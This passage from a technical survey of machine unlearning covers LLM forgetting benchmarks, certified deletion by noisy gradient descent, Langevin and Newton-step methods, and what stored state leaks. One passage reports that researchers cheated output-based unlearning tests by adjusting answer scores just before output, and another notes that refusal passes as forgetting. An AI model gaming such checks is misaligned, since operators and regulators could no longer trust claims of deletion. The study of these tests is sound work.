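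### Facts and skills without a forget set

An operator of a large language model may want to stop it from explaining how to build a weapon, or to remove all information about a living person from it. Retraining without a particular document does not achieve this if thousands of other documents contain the same information. The unlearned model could match the retrained one perfectly and still reveal that information.

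Yoon and colleagues show that such requests are hard to define precisely. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A request to forget Stephen King might cover the author's life, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. They add that the main difficulty is deciding what the model may say, rather than the vagueness of the forget set. That decision is a matter of policy and can't be derived from the training data.

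Their conclusion is to keep retraining as the baseline and restrict the word. Only the removal of a precisely specified set of data should count as "machine unlearning", and work with other aims should go by other names. They sort that work by what it does:

- suppression, which lowers the probability of particular outputs;
- obfuscation, which scrambles the model's internal representations so that its answers on a topic become unreliable;
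- editing, which replaces one answer with another;
- refusal training, which teaches the model to decline;
- filters and other controls that leave the weights unchanged.

The choice of word affects how researchers measure success. Many evaluations say a model has forgotten when it no longer reproduces a reference answer. A retrained model might still get the answer partly right, so a score of zero can mean that the model has moved away from the retrained model. A model that refuses every question would score very well on these evaluations. Yoon and colleagues examine four widely used benchmarks.

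| Benchmark | What it measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Forgetting of a specified set of examples | Yes, with a statistical test on how the models rate right and wrong answers |
| MUSE | Several criteria, including copied text, remembered knowledge and privacy leakage | For privacy leakage, but not for the memorisation scores |
| RWKU | Suppression of real-world knowledge under varied and hostile questioning | No |
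| WMDP | Accuracy on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions | No |

Some later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and score only whether the answers have disappeared. Yoon and colleagues also cite evidence that seemingly erased information can return when someone rephrases the question, fine-tunes the model a little further, or stores its weights at lower precision.

Skills raise the opposite problem. Suppose a company has to make a model unlearn a dataset of mathematical reasoning that the company had no right to use. Blocking the questions in that dataset would satisfy an output test, but the model might keep a general ability it gained from the data. Comparison with retraining gives a clear standard, because it lets the model keep the ability only if the retrained model would have it too.

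The proposal therefore answers only part of the objection. Its stricter vocabulary prevents anyone from presenting a refusal as a deletion, and it preserves a standard that suits withdrawn or unlicensed data. But it does not help an operator who needs a model to lose a dangerous skill. For that purpose, the retrained model is the wrong target, and an (ε, δ) certificate would show only that the model is close to a retrained one, which does not establish that the skill is gone.

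### Trying to restore the retrained model

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, accept the retrained model as the target for language models and ask how close current methods come to it. They trained nine small open models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary text, invented facts to be forgotten later, and invented facts to be kept. They also trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. With several random seeds per model, this gave 45 test cases and 820 candidate unlearned models.

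Suppression methods, which train the model to give low probability to the forgotten answers, ended up about twice as far from the reference model as methods designed to restore the model's earlier behaviour. Their KL divergence from the reference, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities, was about 5 to 7, compared with about 2 to 4 for the restoration methods. Suppression made the forgotten answers far less likely than they would be in a model that had never learned them.

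However, those distances were computed on wordings used in training. On new paraphrases, candidates that had looked adequate retained much of the information they should have lost. Their loss on those facts was 2.82 nats lower than it would have been if the facts had never been learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. One of the restoration methods also had this fault, because it adjusts the model's outputs on particular phrasings, as suppression does. Methods that change the weights more directly removed the facts across phrasings but damaged facts that the model should have kept.

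Yang and Yeung then looked for a test that needs no retrained model. Their screen checks whether a candidate model gives the forgotten facts probabilities as low as those it gives similar facts it was never trained on, using the original base model as the baseline. The screen can reject a model only if it includes enough unseen facts. With four forgotten facts and four unseen ones, the ranking has 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. After correction for 20 candidates, rejection requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much forgotten information it retained. With 16 unseen facts, there are 4,845 arrangements, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

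Passing the screen is weak evidence of success. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within a tolerance of 0.93 nats. The tolerance came from repeated retraining, since two runs on the same data can differ by about that much.

A stricter test also set fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on how far the model drifted when the researchers retaught it the forgotten facts. Only three candidates passed, but the retrained reference itself passed in only one of 45 cases, so the limits were wrong. After Yang and Yeung reset the limits based on the reference's performance, the procedure selected a candidate in 15 cases and none in the other 30. The selected models were within 0.80 nats of the reference on new paraphrases, compared with 5.17 for models chosen by the usual measure. This comparison favours their procedure, which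 selects models on the same quantities that it reports.

These tests offer no (ε, δ) guarantee, and someone can deliberately cheat them. Yang and Yeung took models that still held the facts they were supposed to forget and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the corresponding answers just before output. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that relied on its outputs.

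## Gradient descent with noise for strongly convex models

An operator can provably match a retrained model when the training loss is strongly convex, although matching is the wrong aim for some requests. The usual example is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For such models, a short run of gradient descent followed by random noise satisfies even the strict certificate, which covers the saved state as well as the released model. Neel and colleagues gave the algorithm and proved one theorem for each kind of certificate.

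### Training, updating and publishing

The algorithm consists of three procedures. They treat a model as a list of d weights that must stay inside some bounded set.

- Training starts from any allowed weights and takes T steps of gradient descent on the average loss over the dataset. The result is the first secret model, s₀.
- Updating adds or removes the requested record, starts from a saved model and takes Tᵢ gradient steps on the average loss over the new dataset, Dᵢ. The result is sᵢ.
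- Publishing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of sᵢ and releases the result, pᵢ.

A gradient step subtracts 2/(m + M) times the gradient from the weights, where m is the strong convexity constant and M is the smoothness constant. If the new weights fall outside the allowed set, the algorithm moves them to the nearest allowed point. Each step computes one gradient per record, so 34 steps on 100,000 records take 3.4 million gradient computations.

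Both certificates use these procedures. The output-only version starts the next update from the secret model sᵢ, while the full-state version starts from the published model pᵢ, which requires more steps and more noise.

The loss on every record must also be Lipschitz with constant L. A loss can be both strongly convex and Lipschitz only on a bounded set. Strong convexity makes the gradients at two points differ by at least m times the distance between the points, while the Lipschitz condition limits the length of each gradient to L. Any two points in the set can therefore be at most 2L/m apart. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, call this combination of conditions "a highly constrained setting".

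The worked example below uses L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1, n = 100,000 records, d = 100 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

### A certificate for the released model

The proof starts with how far one record can move the minimum of the average loss. Let s be the distance between the minimum for all n records and the minimum without record z. At the new minimum, the average loss over all n records exceeds its lowest value by at least (m/2)·s², because the loss is strongly convex. But the new minimum is the best point for the other n − 1 records, so they add nothing to this excess. Only z can add to it, and by at most Ls/n. Therefore

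(m/2)·s² ≤ L·s/n, and so s ≤ 2L/(mn).

In the example, one deletion moves the minimum by at most 0.0002. Neel and colleagues assume that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size, so for later updates they use twice this bound, J = 4L/(mn) = 0.0004.

Gradient descent then closes the distance to the new minimum at a known rate. In one dimension, if the loss has constant curvature c, the gradient at distance x from the minimum is cx. A step of the chosen size leaves a distance of |1 − 2c/(m + M)|·x. Since c lies between m and M, the remaining distance is at most γx, where

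γ = (M − m)/(M + m).

The same factor applies in any number of dimensions. In the example, γ is 0.818, so 34 steps reduce the distance by a factor of about 920.

An induction extends this to any number of updates. Suppose the secret model is within distance g of the current minimum. The next request moves the minimum by at most J, so the update starts within g + J of its target, and K steps reduce this to γ^K·(g + J). The result is no larger than g if

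g = J·γ^K/(1 − γ^K).

The same bound then holds after every later update, because each new run of gradient descent shrinks the errors from old requests along with the newest one. With K = 34, g is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The learner has to reach the same accuracy when it trains from scratch. It needs at most K + log(Dmn/2L)/log(1/γ) steps if the allowed set has diameter D. For the widest possible set, where D = 2L/m, this bound is K + log(n)/log(1/γ), or 92 steps in the example.

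The updated model and the retrained model are now both within g of the same minimum, so they are at most Δ = 2g apart. The formula for Gaussian noise, solved for σ, gives

σ = Δ / (√(2 log(1/δ) + 2ε) − √(2 log(1/δ))).

The denominator is the largest gap the certificate allows, in units of σ. It is 0.187 in the example, so a gap of 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ requires σ of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. This is Theorem 3.1. The bound on the gap holds for every sequence of updates, so, as Neel and colleagues remark, the guarantee still applies when people choose their requests after seeing earlier releases. But, as in Chourasia and Shah's three-number example, the choice of which records to delete may still reveal information about a deleted record.

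### A certificate for the saved state

If the operator keeps only the published model, the next update starts from noisy weights. With the σ just calculated, the noise vector has length about σ√d, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a hundred times the gap g. Gradient descent has to remove most of this noise before the operator can add new noise.

The steps shrink old noise at the same rate as any other error. If the noise in each earlier release had a length of at most Nσ, the induction puts the updated model within

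(γ^K/(1 − γ^K))·(J + Nσ)

of the minimum. The bound now contains σ, which creates a circular problem. Larger noise hides a larger gap, but it also enlarges the gap at the next update. If too much old noise survives the K steps, no value of σ is large enough. The strict certificate therefore needs a minimum number of steps, whereas the output-only certificate can make up for any shortage of steps with noise.

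A Gaussian vector has no maximum length, so the proof of Theorem 3.2 has to allow for bad luck. It reserves half of δ for the chance that the noise in any of the i earlier releases was unusually long, and half for the comparison between the two noisy models. Each earlier release gets a failure probability of δ/(2i). At that level, Neel and colleagues bound the length of the noise by √(2d)·log(4di/δ) times σ. They then run enough extra steps to cancel the logarithm:

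Tᵢ = K + log(log(4di/δ))/log(1/γ).

What remains of the old noise after Tᵢ steps is at most what K steps would leave of a vector of length √(2d)·σ. The theorem's conditions on K and σ, with ℓ = log(2/δ), are

K ≥ log( √(2d) / ((1 − γ)·(√(2ℓ + ε) − √(2ℓ))) ) / log(1/γ), and

σ = 2J·γ^K / ((1 − γ^K)·(√(2ℓ + 3ε) − √(2ℓ + 2ε))).

The differences between square roots divide up the gap that the certificate tolerates. In the example, this gap is 0.183σ at δ/2. The condition on K keeps the leftover noise below 0.092σ, and the formula for σ keeps the rest, which comes from the movement of the minimum and the unfinished convergence, at or below 0.089σ.

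In the example, K must be at least 33.6, which rounds up to 34 steps. The first update needs 14.9 more, for a total of 49 after rounding up. The noise level is 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.1 times that of the output-only version with 34 steps.

This comparison understates how much more noise the strict version needs, because that version also runs 15 more steps. If the output-only version also ran 49 steps, its noise would fall to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the strict version would need 43 times as much.

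Most of that difference comes from loose bounds in the proof. In the example, the theorem allows for a noise vector 280σ long. By a standard bound, the length of a Gaussian vector exceeds σ(√d + √(2 log(1/β))) with probability at most β, which gives only 15.4σ at the same failure probability. With this bound, one extra step is enough instead of fifteen. The formula for σ also gives more noise than necessary. Before new noise is added, the updated and retrained models are at most 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.015σ apart, and the certificate allows a distance of up to 0.183σ, so σ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ is enough.

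| Certificate and proof | Steps at the first update | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only, Theorem 3.1 | 34 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Output-only, Theorem 3.1 | 49 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Full-state, Theorem 3.2 | 49 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Full-state, sharper bounds | 35 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Full-state, sharper bounds | 49 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the sharper bounds, giving up the secret state requires one extra gradient step and 12% more noise, so an operator with a loss like this one has little reason to keep a secret model.

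Updating the model is only modestly faster than retraining it. Training from scratch takes 92 steps in the example, so an output-only update is 2.7 times faster and a strict update under Theorem 3.2 is 1.9 times faster. The advantage grows slowly with the size of the dataset. With a hundred times as many records, training would take 115 steps, while each update would take as many steps as before. Gradient descent converges so quickly on a strongly convex loss that starting near the minimum saves only a fixed number of steps.

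### The update counter

Because Tᵢ depends on i, the system has to store the update counter, which Definition 2.4 leaves out of the comparison. Anyone who saw a counter value of 1 could distinguish the system from a freshly retrained one with certainty, so a certificate that covered everything saved would fail for every ε.

The counter can reveal how many people left, though it contains no names. Suppose a system started with 100,000 records and has 100,010 after 30 updates. The additions must outnumber the deletions by 10, so there were 20 additions and 10 deletions. If an observer already knows that only one person could have asked to leave, a count of one deletion confirms that the person did.

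An observer can learn much less from the running time than from the counter. With step counts rounded up, the first update in the example takes 49 steps, the next 145 take 50 each, later ones take 51 until about the 36,000th, and the millionth takes 52.

Later papers exclude the counter from what they protect. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) treats the number of requests so far and the size and privacy level of each request as public. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies only the released models and notes that observable iteration counts, timing or aborted runs "would require an additional analysis".

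The operator can remove the counter by always running enough steps for a fixed maximum number of updates, which adds few steps. In the example, a maximum of a million updates requires 52 steps per update, three more than the first update needs, and a maximum of a trillion requires 54. No system will reach a trillion updates, so the operator does not need a counter to check for that limit.

Dividing the failure probability differently would make even the maximum unnecessary. The proof gives every earlier release an equal share, so the shares shrink as releases accumulate. But noise from older releases has gone through more rounds of gradient descent and matters far less. If the most recent of the earlier releases gets a quarter of δ, the one before it an eighth, and so on, the bound no longer depends on i. Combined with the sharper bound on the noise, this allows 35 steps at every update in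 the example.

The noise level σ gives a similar clue, because Theorem 3.2 sets it from n, the size of the original dataset, whereas a system retrained today would use the current size. Anyone who knows the exact value of σ and the other constants can work out n. The operator can prevent this by calculating σ from a round public figure safely below the real size, though this adds slightly more noise.

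### Strong and weak unlearning

Neel and colleagues also classify unlearning algorithms by how their accuracy and computation change over a long sequence of requests. An algorithm is strong if its accuracy does not depend on the length of the sequence and the computation for the i-th update grows at most in proportion to log i. It is weak if its accuracy is still independent of the length but the computation grows polynomially, for example in proportion to i or i².

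These labels don't depend on how much of the system a certificate covers. The algorithm in Theorem 3.1 is strong but keeps a secret state. The algorithm in Theorem 3.2 is also strong, since its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of a logarithm, and it has no secret state.

According to Neel and colleagues, all earlier algorithms were weak. The average time per deletion in Ginart and colleagues' k-means method grows in proportion to the number of deletions. Guo and colleagues' method takes constant time per deletion, but its error grows in proportion to the number of deletions. Neel and colleagues treat the two kinds of growth as equivalent because an algorithm can usually trade time for accuracy.

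The distinction matters to an operator who receives deletion requests for years. A weak algorithm may need much less computation than retraining for the first few deletions and more later on. With a strong algorithm, the operator can decide at the start how much computation to allow for each request.

### Putting the noise into every step

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves old noise in place, whereas Theorem 3.2 treats it as an error to remove. The learner adds Gaussian noise at every gradient step, during both training and unlearning, and the operator saves only the current noisy weights. After enough steps, the weights follow a stable distribution that depends on the dataset and not on the starting point. Unlearning continues the same noisy process on the retained data until the distribution of the weights is close to the stable distribution for that data.

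This helps because the retrained model contains the same kind of noise. In the proof, we can treat both models as having received the same random draws, so the noise cancels when we compare them and only the effect of the deleted record has to shrink. Theorem 3.2 instead measures each model's distance from a noise-free minimum, so old noise counts in full.

Chien, Wang and colleagues, in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), developed this argument for training on small batches. They divide the n records into batches of size b and go through the batches in the same order each time. For a strongly convex loss and a well-trained model, K passes over the data bring the Rényi divergence of order α down to at most

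(αZ²/(2ησ²))·c^(2Kn/b), with c = 1 − ηm.

Here η is the step size, σ sets the noise in each step, and Z bounds the distance between the two models before unlearning starts. When a single batch contains all the records, Z is 2L/(mn), the same bound on the effect of one record as in Theorem 3.1. The operator has to keep the division into batches, but the bound holds for any fixed division, so it still applies if a thief reads the division. The definition here replaces the deleted record with another one instead of making the dataset smaller.

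Chien and colleagues compared the methods on penalised logistic regression, using it to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and photographs of cats from photographs of ships. Each method had to handle 100 deletions in a row at ε = 1 without keeping a secret state. At similar accuracy, the new method needed about 10% as many gradient computations as Neel and colleagues' algorithm when it used all the data at each step, and about 2% as many with batches of 128. In a test with a single deletion, they had to let Neel and colleagues' algorithm keep its secret state, because without one it could not give any guarantee in fewer than ten passes.

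The earlier Langevin method was less suited to long sequences of requests. Its proof doubles the order of the Rényi divergence with every request, so the required number of steps grows quickly. The method used 40% fewer steps than Neel and colleagues' algorithm when deleting 20 records at a time, but could need more steps when deleting five.

Benarroch and colleagues reduced the computation further by changing the reference model. For the tenth deletion request, the usual reference is a model retrained without any of the ten deleted groups. They instead compare the released model with the one the same system would have produced if only the tenth group had never been in the data and the first nine deletions had happened as they did. The system keeps no secret state, and a fixed number of steps per request is enough, because the comparison does not count earlier deletions again.

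In their test on handwritten digits, with 50 single-record deletions at ε = 0.5, this took five steps per request, compared with about 340 for Neel and colleagues' strict algorithm. The loss was harder to minimise than in the worked example, with M/m of about 51 instead of 10, so each step was guaranteed to shrink the distance by only 4%.

In exchange, the guarantee is narrower. Each deleted group gets its own certificate, and these do not combine into one covering all the groups. The guarantee also assumes that people leave independently of one another and that the operator withdraws the old model when a new one appears. Benarroch and colleagues tested related requests by planting 16 copies of a mislabelled image as one user's data and measuring how well an attacker could detect them, on a scale where the certificate allowed 0.30. The attack reached 0.15 when the user's data left in one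 request, but 0.91 when it left in eight separate requests, each with its own certificate.

Neel and colleagues' algorithm may be the best choice for large groups of records. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) states that, to its authors' knowledge, the algorithm still has the best asymptotic rates for them.

### Losses that are convex but not strongly convex

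Without strong convexity, removing one record may move the minimum a long way, and the loss may have many minima. To fix this, Neel and colleagues add a penalty of m/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. If the original loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and M-smooth, the penalised loss is m-strongly convex, (L + mD)-Lipschitz and (M + m)-smooth. The output-only proof then applies to it unchanged.

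The penalty can raise the original loss by up to about mD², but a smaller m leaves the minimum more sensitive to single records, so the operator has to add more noise. Theorem 3.4 balances the two with

m = ( L·M^(3/2)·√(d log(1/δ)) / (D·ε·n·K) )^(2/5).

For the worked example's set of diameter 1 and 34 steps, this gives m of about 0.01. The factor γ is then 0.98, so 34 steps only halve the distance to the minimum. The noise level rises to 0.04, nearly 9,000 times that of the strongly convex example. With 100 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.4, in a set of diameter 1.

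Multiplying the number of records by 100 reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of only about 6 here, compared with 10,000 for a strongly convex loss. A weak version of the algorithm raises the factor of 6 to 10 by running i²·K steps at the i-th update. With K = 34, that is 136 steps at the second update and 3,400 at the tenth.

Both versions keep a secret state, since Neel and colleagues found no useful full-state certificate for such losses. They don't explain why, but their formulas suggest it is because retraining takes fewer steps. Theorem 3.2 does apply to the penalised loss, but in the example it requires about 580 steps per update, because each step removes only 2% of the old noise. Sharper bounds would reduce this to about 220. Ordinary gradient descent from scratch needs only M/(2m) steps, or 49, to bring the error on the original loss down to mD², which is about the error the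 penalty already adds. Retraining is also exact and needs no noise, so an operator would gain nothing from the strict update.

Choosing another penalty does not help, because the minimum number of steps and the computation needed for retraining both grow in proportion to 1/m. The problem disappears only if the operator wants the penalty for reasons other than unlearning, as many users of logistic regression do. The penalised model is then the right reference, and its loss is already strongly convex.

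### Whether later work has closed the gap

In theory, adding noise at every step gives a full-state certificate for convex losses. Theorem 3.2 of *Langevin Unlearning* shows that the Rényi divergence keeps falling for any smooth convex loss on a bounded set, with no penalty and no secret state. However, the guaranteed speed depends on a constant that grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. If the set's radius, the step size, the Lipschitz constant and the smoothness constant are all 1, the worst-case bound for halving the divergence at order 2 is about 220,000 steps with σ = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁶ with σ = 0.5. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential dependence may be loose, and their experiments use only strongly convex losses.

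The batch version has a far better bound for one deletion. Without strong convexity, the divergence after K passes is at most

(αZ²/(2ησ²))·b/(Kn).

It falls in proportion to 1/K rather than exponentially, so halving it takes twice as many passes. The distance Z can also grow during training, and after T passes it is at most the smaller of 2ηLT/b and the diameter of the allowed set. Chien and colleagues give an example with a diameter of 10, batches of 128, and η = L = 1. After 64 passes Z is 1, and unlearning needs a hundredth of the steps that the same bound requires from an arbitrary starting point. After 640 passes Z reaches 10, and unlearning needs as many steps as it would from an arbitrary starting point.

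The result assumes that training has run long enough for the weights to reach their stable distribution, but the saving depends on training having been short. Chien and colleagues say that the saving remains for moderate T, and conjecture that extending the result beyond strong convexity needs a better analysis.

Repeated deletions are a further difficulty. Their theorem for a sequence of requests assumes strong convexity, so the distance left over from earlier requests shrinks each time. If c is set to 1 in the same recursion, that distance doesn't shrink, and each request adds another Z. The number of steps then grows with the square of the number of requests, which makes the algorithm weak in Neel and colleagues' sense. In the example with 64 passes, the advantage over retraining from scratch would be gone by the tenth request.

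Mu and Klabjan's method for convex losses rewinds to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training, instead of starting from the final model, and then takes K steps on the retained data. An earlier checkpoint gives a result closer to retraining because the deleted record had less time to influence it. For one deleted record, the expected distance from the retrained model is at most 2ηL(T − K)/n.

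The checkpoint is a secret state because it contains no noise and depends on the deleted record. An operator could erase it after the first deletion and keep only the noisy release and the retained data. That would protect the deleted record if the stored state were later stolen, but the operator would have no checkpoint to rewind to for the next deletion request.

The noise is also a problem when training uses random batches. The proof bounds only the average distance between the two models, and converting this bound into a certificate multiplies the noise by 1/δ. With T = 100, K = 50, η = L = 1, 100,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise level is about 5,300, which would make any ordinary model useless. If each step uses all the data, the distance is no longer random and a noise level of about 0.005 is enough. When gradient descent starts from the final model, as in Neel and colleagues'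 method, Mu and Klabjan prove a guarantee only for strongly convex losses, but they no longer need the loss to be Lipschitz.

*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together without a central server, still handles general convex losses by adding a quadratic penalty, as Neel and colleagues did in 2020. Benarroch and colleagues' method also requires strong convexity. For a loss that is only convex, these methods offer a full-state certificate for a single deletion, with a computational saving that depends on training being short, but none gives a practical certificate for a long sequence of deletions.

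## Newton updates and exact deletion, and what each leaves in memory

Gradient descent needs many steps because it uses only the slope of the loss. A Newton update also uses the curvature, so on a large dataset a single update usually ends very close to the retrained model, and a little noise can hide the remaining difference. For a few learners, the operator can compute the retrained model exactly and needs no noise. Whether any of these methods qualifies for a full-state certificate depends mostly on what it stores besides the weights.

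### One Newton step

Guo and colleagues train a linear model by minimising the summed loss of n records plus a penalty of λn/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, so each record brings an equal share of the penalty. At the trained weights w, the gradients of all the records, penalty shares included, sum to zero. If the deleted record's gradient is g, the remaining gradients sum to −g. The Hessian H of the remaining loss gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, so the update

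w⁻ = w + H⁻¹g

would cancel −g exactly if the curvature were the same everywhere.

Suppose a logistic model's only weight is an intercept, and 600 of its 1,000 training labels are positive. Ignoring the penalty, the trained weight is log(600/400), or 0.405465. Retraining without one of the positive labels would give log(599/400), or 0.403797. The Newton update misses this value by about 0.0000003, or one six-thousandth of the change in the weight.

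Theorem 1 bounds the gradient that remains after the update. In this section, C is the greatest length of the gradient of one record's loss, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss changes. If no input is longer than 1, the leftover gradient has a length of at most

4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

The deleted record's gradient g has length at most 2C, and the loss on the n − 1 remaining records has curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the update moves the weights by at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Over that move, the curvature of this loss changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the distance moved. The gradient left after the update is at most this change in curvature times the same distance.

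For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01. Since the curvature is at least about 10,000, the updated weights are within 0.000001 of the new minimum. Deleting the record could have moved the minimum by up to 0.0002.

The leftover gradient is small, but it reveals the deletion because an exactly retrained model has a gradient of zero. Anyone with the retained data can compute the gradient at the released weights. In the intercept example, the leftover gradient would be about 2.3 times as large if the deleted label had been negative, so its size reveals the label. With more weights, its direction also reveals information about the deleted record. If each input is one of ten categories with its own weight, and the penalty is small, nearly all of the leftover gradient falls on the weight for the deleted record's category.

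### Noise in the training loss

To hide the leftover, u, Guo and colleagues add a linear term, bᵀw, to the training loss, where the operator draws the vector b at random once per training run. At the minimum of the new loss, the gradient of the original loss is −b instead of zero. An observer who computes that gradient gets −b for a retrained model and u − b for an unlearned one. If b varies by much more than the size of u, the observer cannot reliably tell the two models apart.

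Theorem 2 states this in terms of densities. If shifting b by the greatest possible length of u changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^ε, then the densities of the unlearned and retrained weights also differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

A bound on the length of u is not quite enough, because u can depend on b. For example, an unlearner could round b to a fine grid and return the weights that minimise the loss with the rounded vector. Then u would be tiny, but the weights would fall in a countable set that retraining almost never hits. The Newton update changes smoothly with b, so its distribution should be close to the one in the theorem, but Theorem 2 does not bound the difference.

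Theorem 3 allows two distributions for b. If the density falls exponentially with the length of b, the certificate holds with δ = 0. If each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it holds with δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2), as long as the leftover is no longer than σε/c. For δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.4. The exponential distribution makes b much longer when the model has many weights. For a model of 784-pixel images, b would be about six times as long on average as with the Gaussian.

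### The error budget

The operator sets the limit σε/c at training time, and it works as a budget for deletions. Each deletion adds a leftover, and Guo and colleagues prove by induction that the total after T deletions is at most T times the bound for one. Deleting a batch of m records in a single step uses the budget faster. The operator computes the Hessian once for the whole batch, so the bound grows as m², and ten records deleted together can use as much of the budget as a hundred single deletions.

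The bound in Theorem 1 is too pessimistic for small datasets, so the algorithm instead computes one from the data,

γ·‖X‖·‖H⁻¹g‖·‖XH⁻¹g‖,

where X is the matrix of retained inputs and ‖X‖ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The algorithm adds this amount to a running total, β, which starts at zero. When β would exceed σε/c, the operator retrains with a new b. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the computed bounds were several orders of magnitude below the worst case, and the true leftover was far smaller still.

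Guo and colleagues timed the method on four tasks.

| Task | Retraining | One removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, telling 3s from 8s | 15.6 s | 0.04 s | 390 |
| LSUN, ten kinds of scene | 124 s | 0.48 s | 260 |
| SST, positive and negative film reviews | 61.5 s | 0.07 s | 870 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 1.5 h | 0.27 s | 20,000 |

For LSUN and SST, a network trained on public data extracted features from each image or review, and the operator trained and unlearned only a linear model on those features. On LSUN, which had a million images, supporting more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. The SST model reached 89.0% accuracy without support for removals, and supporting many removals lowered this slightly.

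The SVHN experiment had no public network to use, so Guo and colleagues trained one with differential privacy and added its ε to that of the linear model. At a total ε of about 0.1, with ten removals, this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 22.7% for a network that was differentially private throughout. The ratio of 20,000 overstates the speedup because it counts the 1.5 hours needed to retrain the network, while an operator who relies on the network's differential privacy has to retrain only the linear part.

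The time saved by Newton updates matters most when requests need an immediate response. Handling 10,000 LSUN requests one by one takes about 80 minutes with Newton updates and two weeks with retraining. If an operator collects requests for a day and then retrains once, the retraining takes two minutes.

### What the budget leaves on the server

Each update starts from the published weights, so this method needs no secret model. The removal algorithm does not use b after training, and the operator should erase it, because a thief with a copy could add b to the gradient at the released weights and recover the leftover u. The algorithm removes the deleted rows from its copy of the inputs and subtracts their terms from a stored matrix. Apart from rounding errors, both then match what a retrained system would hold.

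The running total β is zero after retraining and normally positive after a Newton update, so it fails the strict test for the same reason as the deletion counter in Neel and colleagues' algorithm.

It also reveals more than that counter, because the amount added depends on the deleted record. On MNIST, oddly shaped digits produced the largest updates and typical ones the smallest, so a thief could tell whether the person who left had an unusual record. After a single deletion, a thief with the retained data and a list of candidates could calculate the β each candidate would have produced and compare it with the stored value. Computers normally store such numbers to about 16 digits, so few wrong candidates would match.

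If every deletion added the same worst-case amount from Theorem 1 to β, then β would record only the number of deletions. To remove that count too, the operator could set the noise for more deletions than will ever be requested and retrain on fixed dates, whether or not anyone's data has been deleted.

Fixed charges would also correct a subtler fault in the certificate for the released model. The computed bound depends on the weights, and so on b. The operator keeps the model when b gives a low total and retrains when b gives a high one, which makes some models rarer than if the operator always retrained. Suppose one draw of b in a hundred would trigger retraining at some deletion. The unlearned models those draws would have produced appear about 1% of the time if the operator always retrains, but only about 0.01% of the time in the system that unlearns. A certificate at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴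 does not allow so large a difference.

How far the repair can move the weights depends strongly on the penalty λ. For a logistic model with 100 weights and a million records, allowing 1,000 deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ requires a σ of about 44 when λ = 0.01, and b then typically moves the weights by no more than about 0.04. When λ = 0.001, by the same calculation, b could move them by up to about 44, a thousand times as far, which could ruin the model.

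### Noise at deletion time

Sekhari and colleagues also use a Newton update but add noise only at deletion time. Their unlearner uses the stored Hessian, whereas Guo and colleagues' reads all the retained records.

Overwriting the old weights after a deletion would not be enough to pass the strict test, because the stored Hessian describes the curvature at those weights. Subtracting the deleted records' terms leaves the retained data's curvature at the old weights, which the deleted records helped determine. A retrained system would store the curvature at its own minimum, and neither matrix contains noise to hide the difference. The operator could recompute the Hessian from the retained records, but the method's main attraction is that nobody has to keep them. Least squares avoids this problem because its curvature is the same at all weights.

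A single Newton step may also end far from the new minimum if the deleted records had a large effect. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, repeat the step until the weights are within a tolerance τ of the minimum, then add noise once. They add a term to the Hessian in proportion to the length of the current gradient. The term keeps the steps short while the weights are far from the minimum and has little effect near it.

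For logistic regression with a strongly convex penalty of strength μ, they prove that the number of steps is at most of the order of

√(r/μ) + log(r/(μτ)).

Here r is the fraction of the data to delete times the model's prediction error on it, measured by the length of the gradient. Deletion therefore takes fewer steps when the forget set is small or the model already predicts it well. The corresponding bound for gradient descent is κ·log(r/(μτ)), where κ is the largest curvature divided by the penalty's curvature. If κ is 100, a tolerance 1,000 times tighter requires about 700 more gradient steps but only about 7 more Newton steps, ignoring constant factors. Each Newton step, however, requires solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as the model has weights.

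Doikov and Koloskova add that the Newton rate, unlike the gradient rate, does not depend on the size of the input data. This is partly because, in the Newton bound, they measure μ relative to the matrix B, the sum of aaᵀ over the retained inputs a, so an ordinary penalty counts as weaker when the inputs are larger. The noise has covariance proportional to B⁻¹, so it is smallest in the directions that the retained data covers best.

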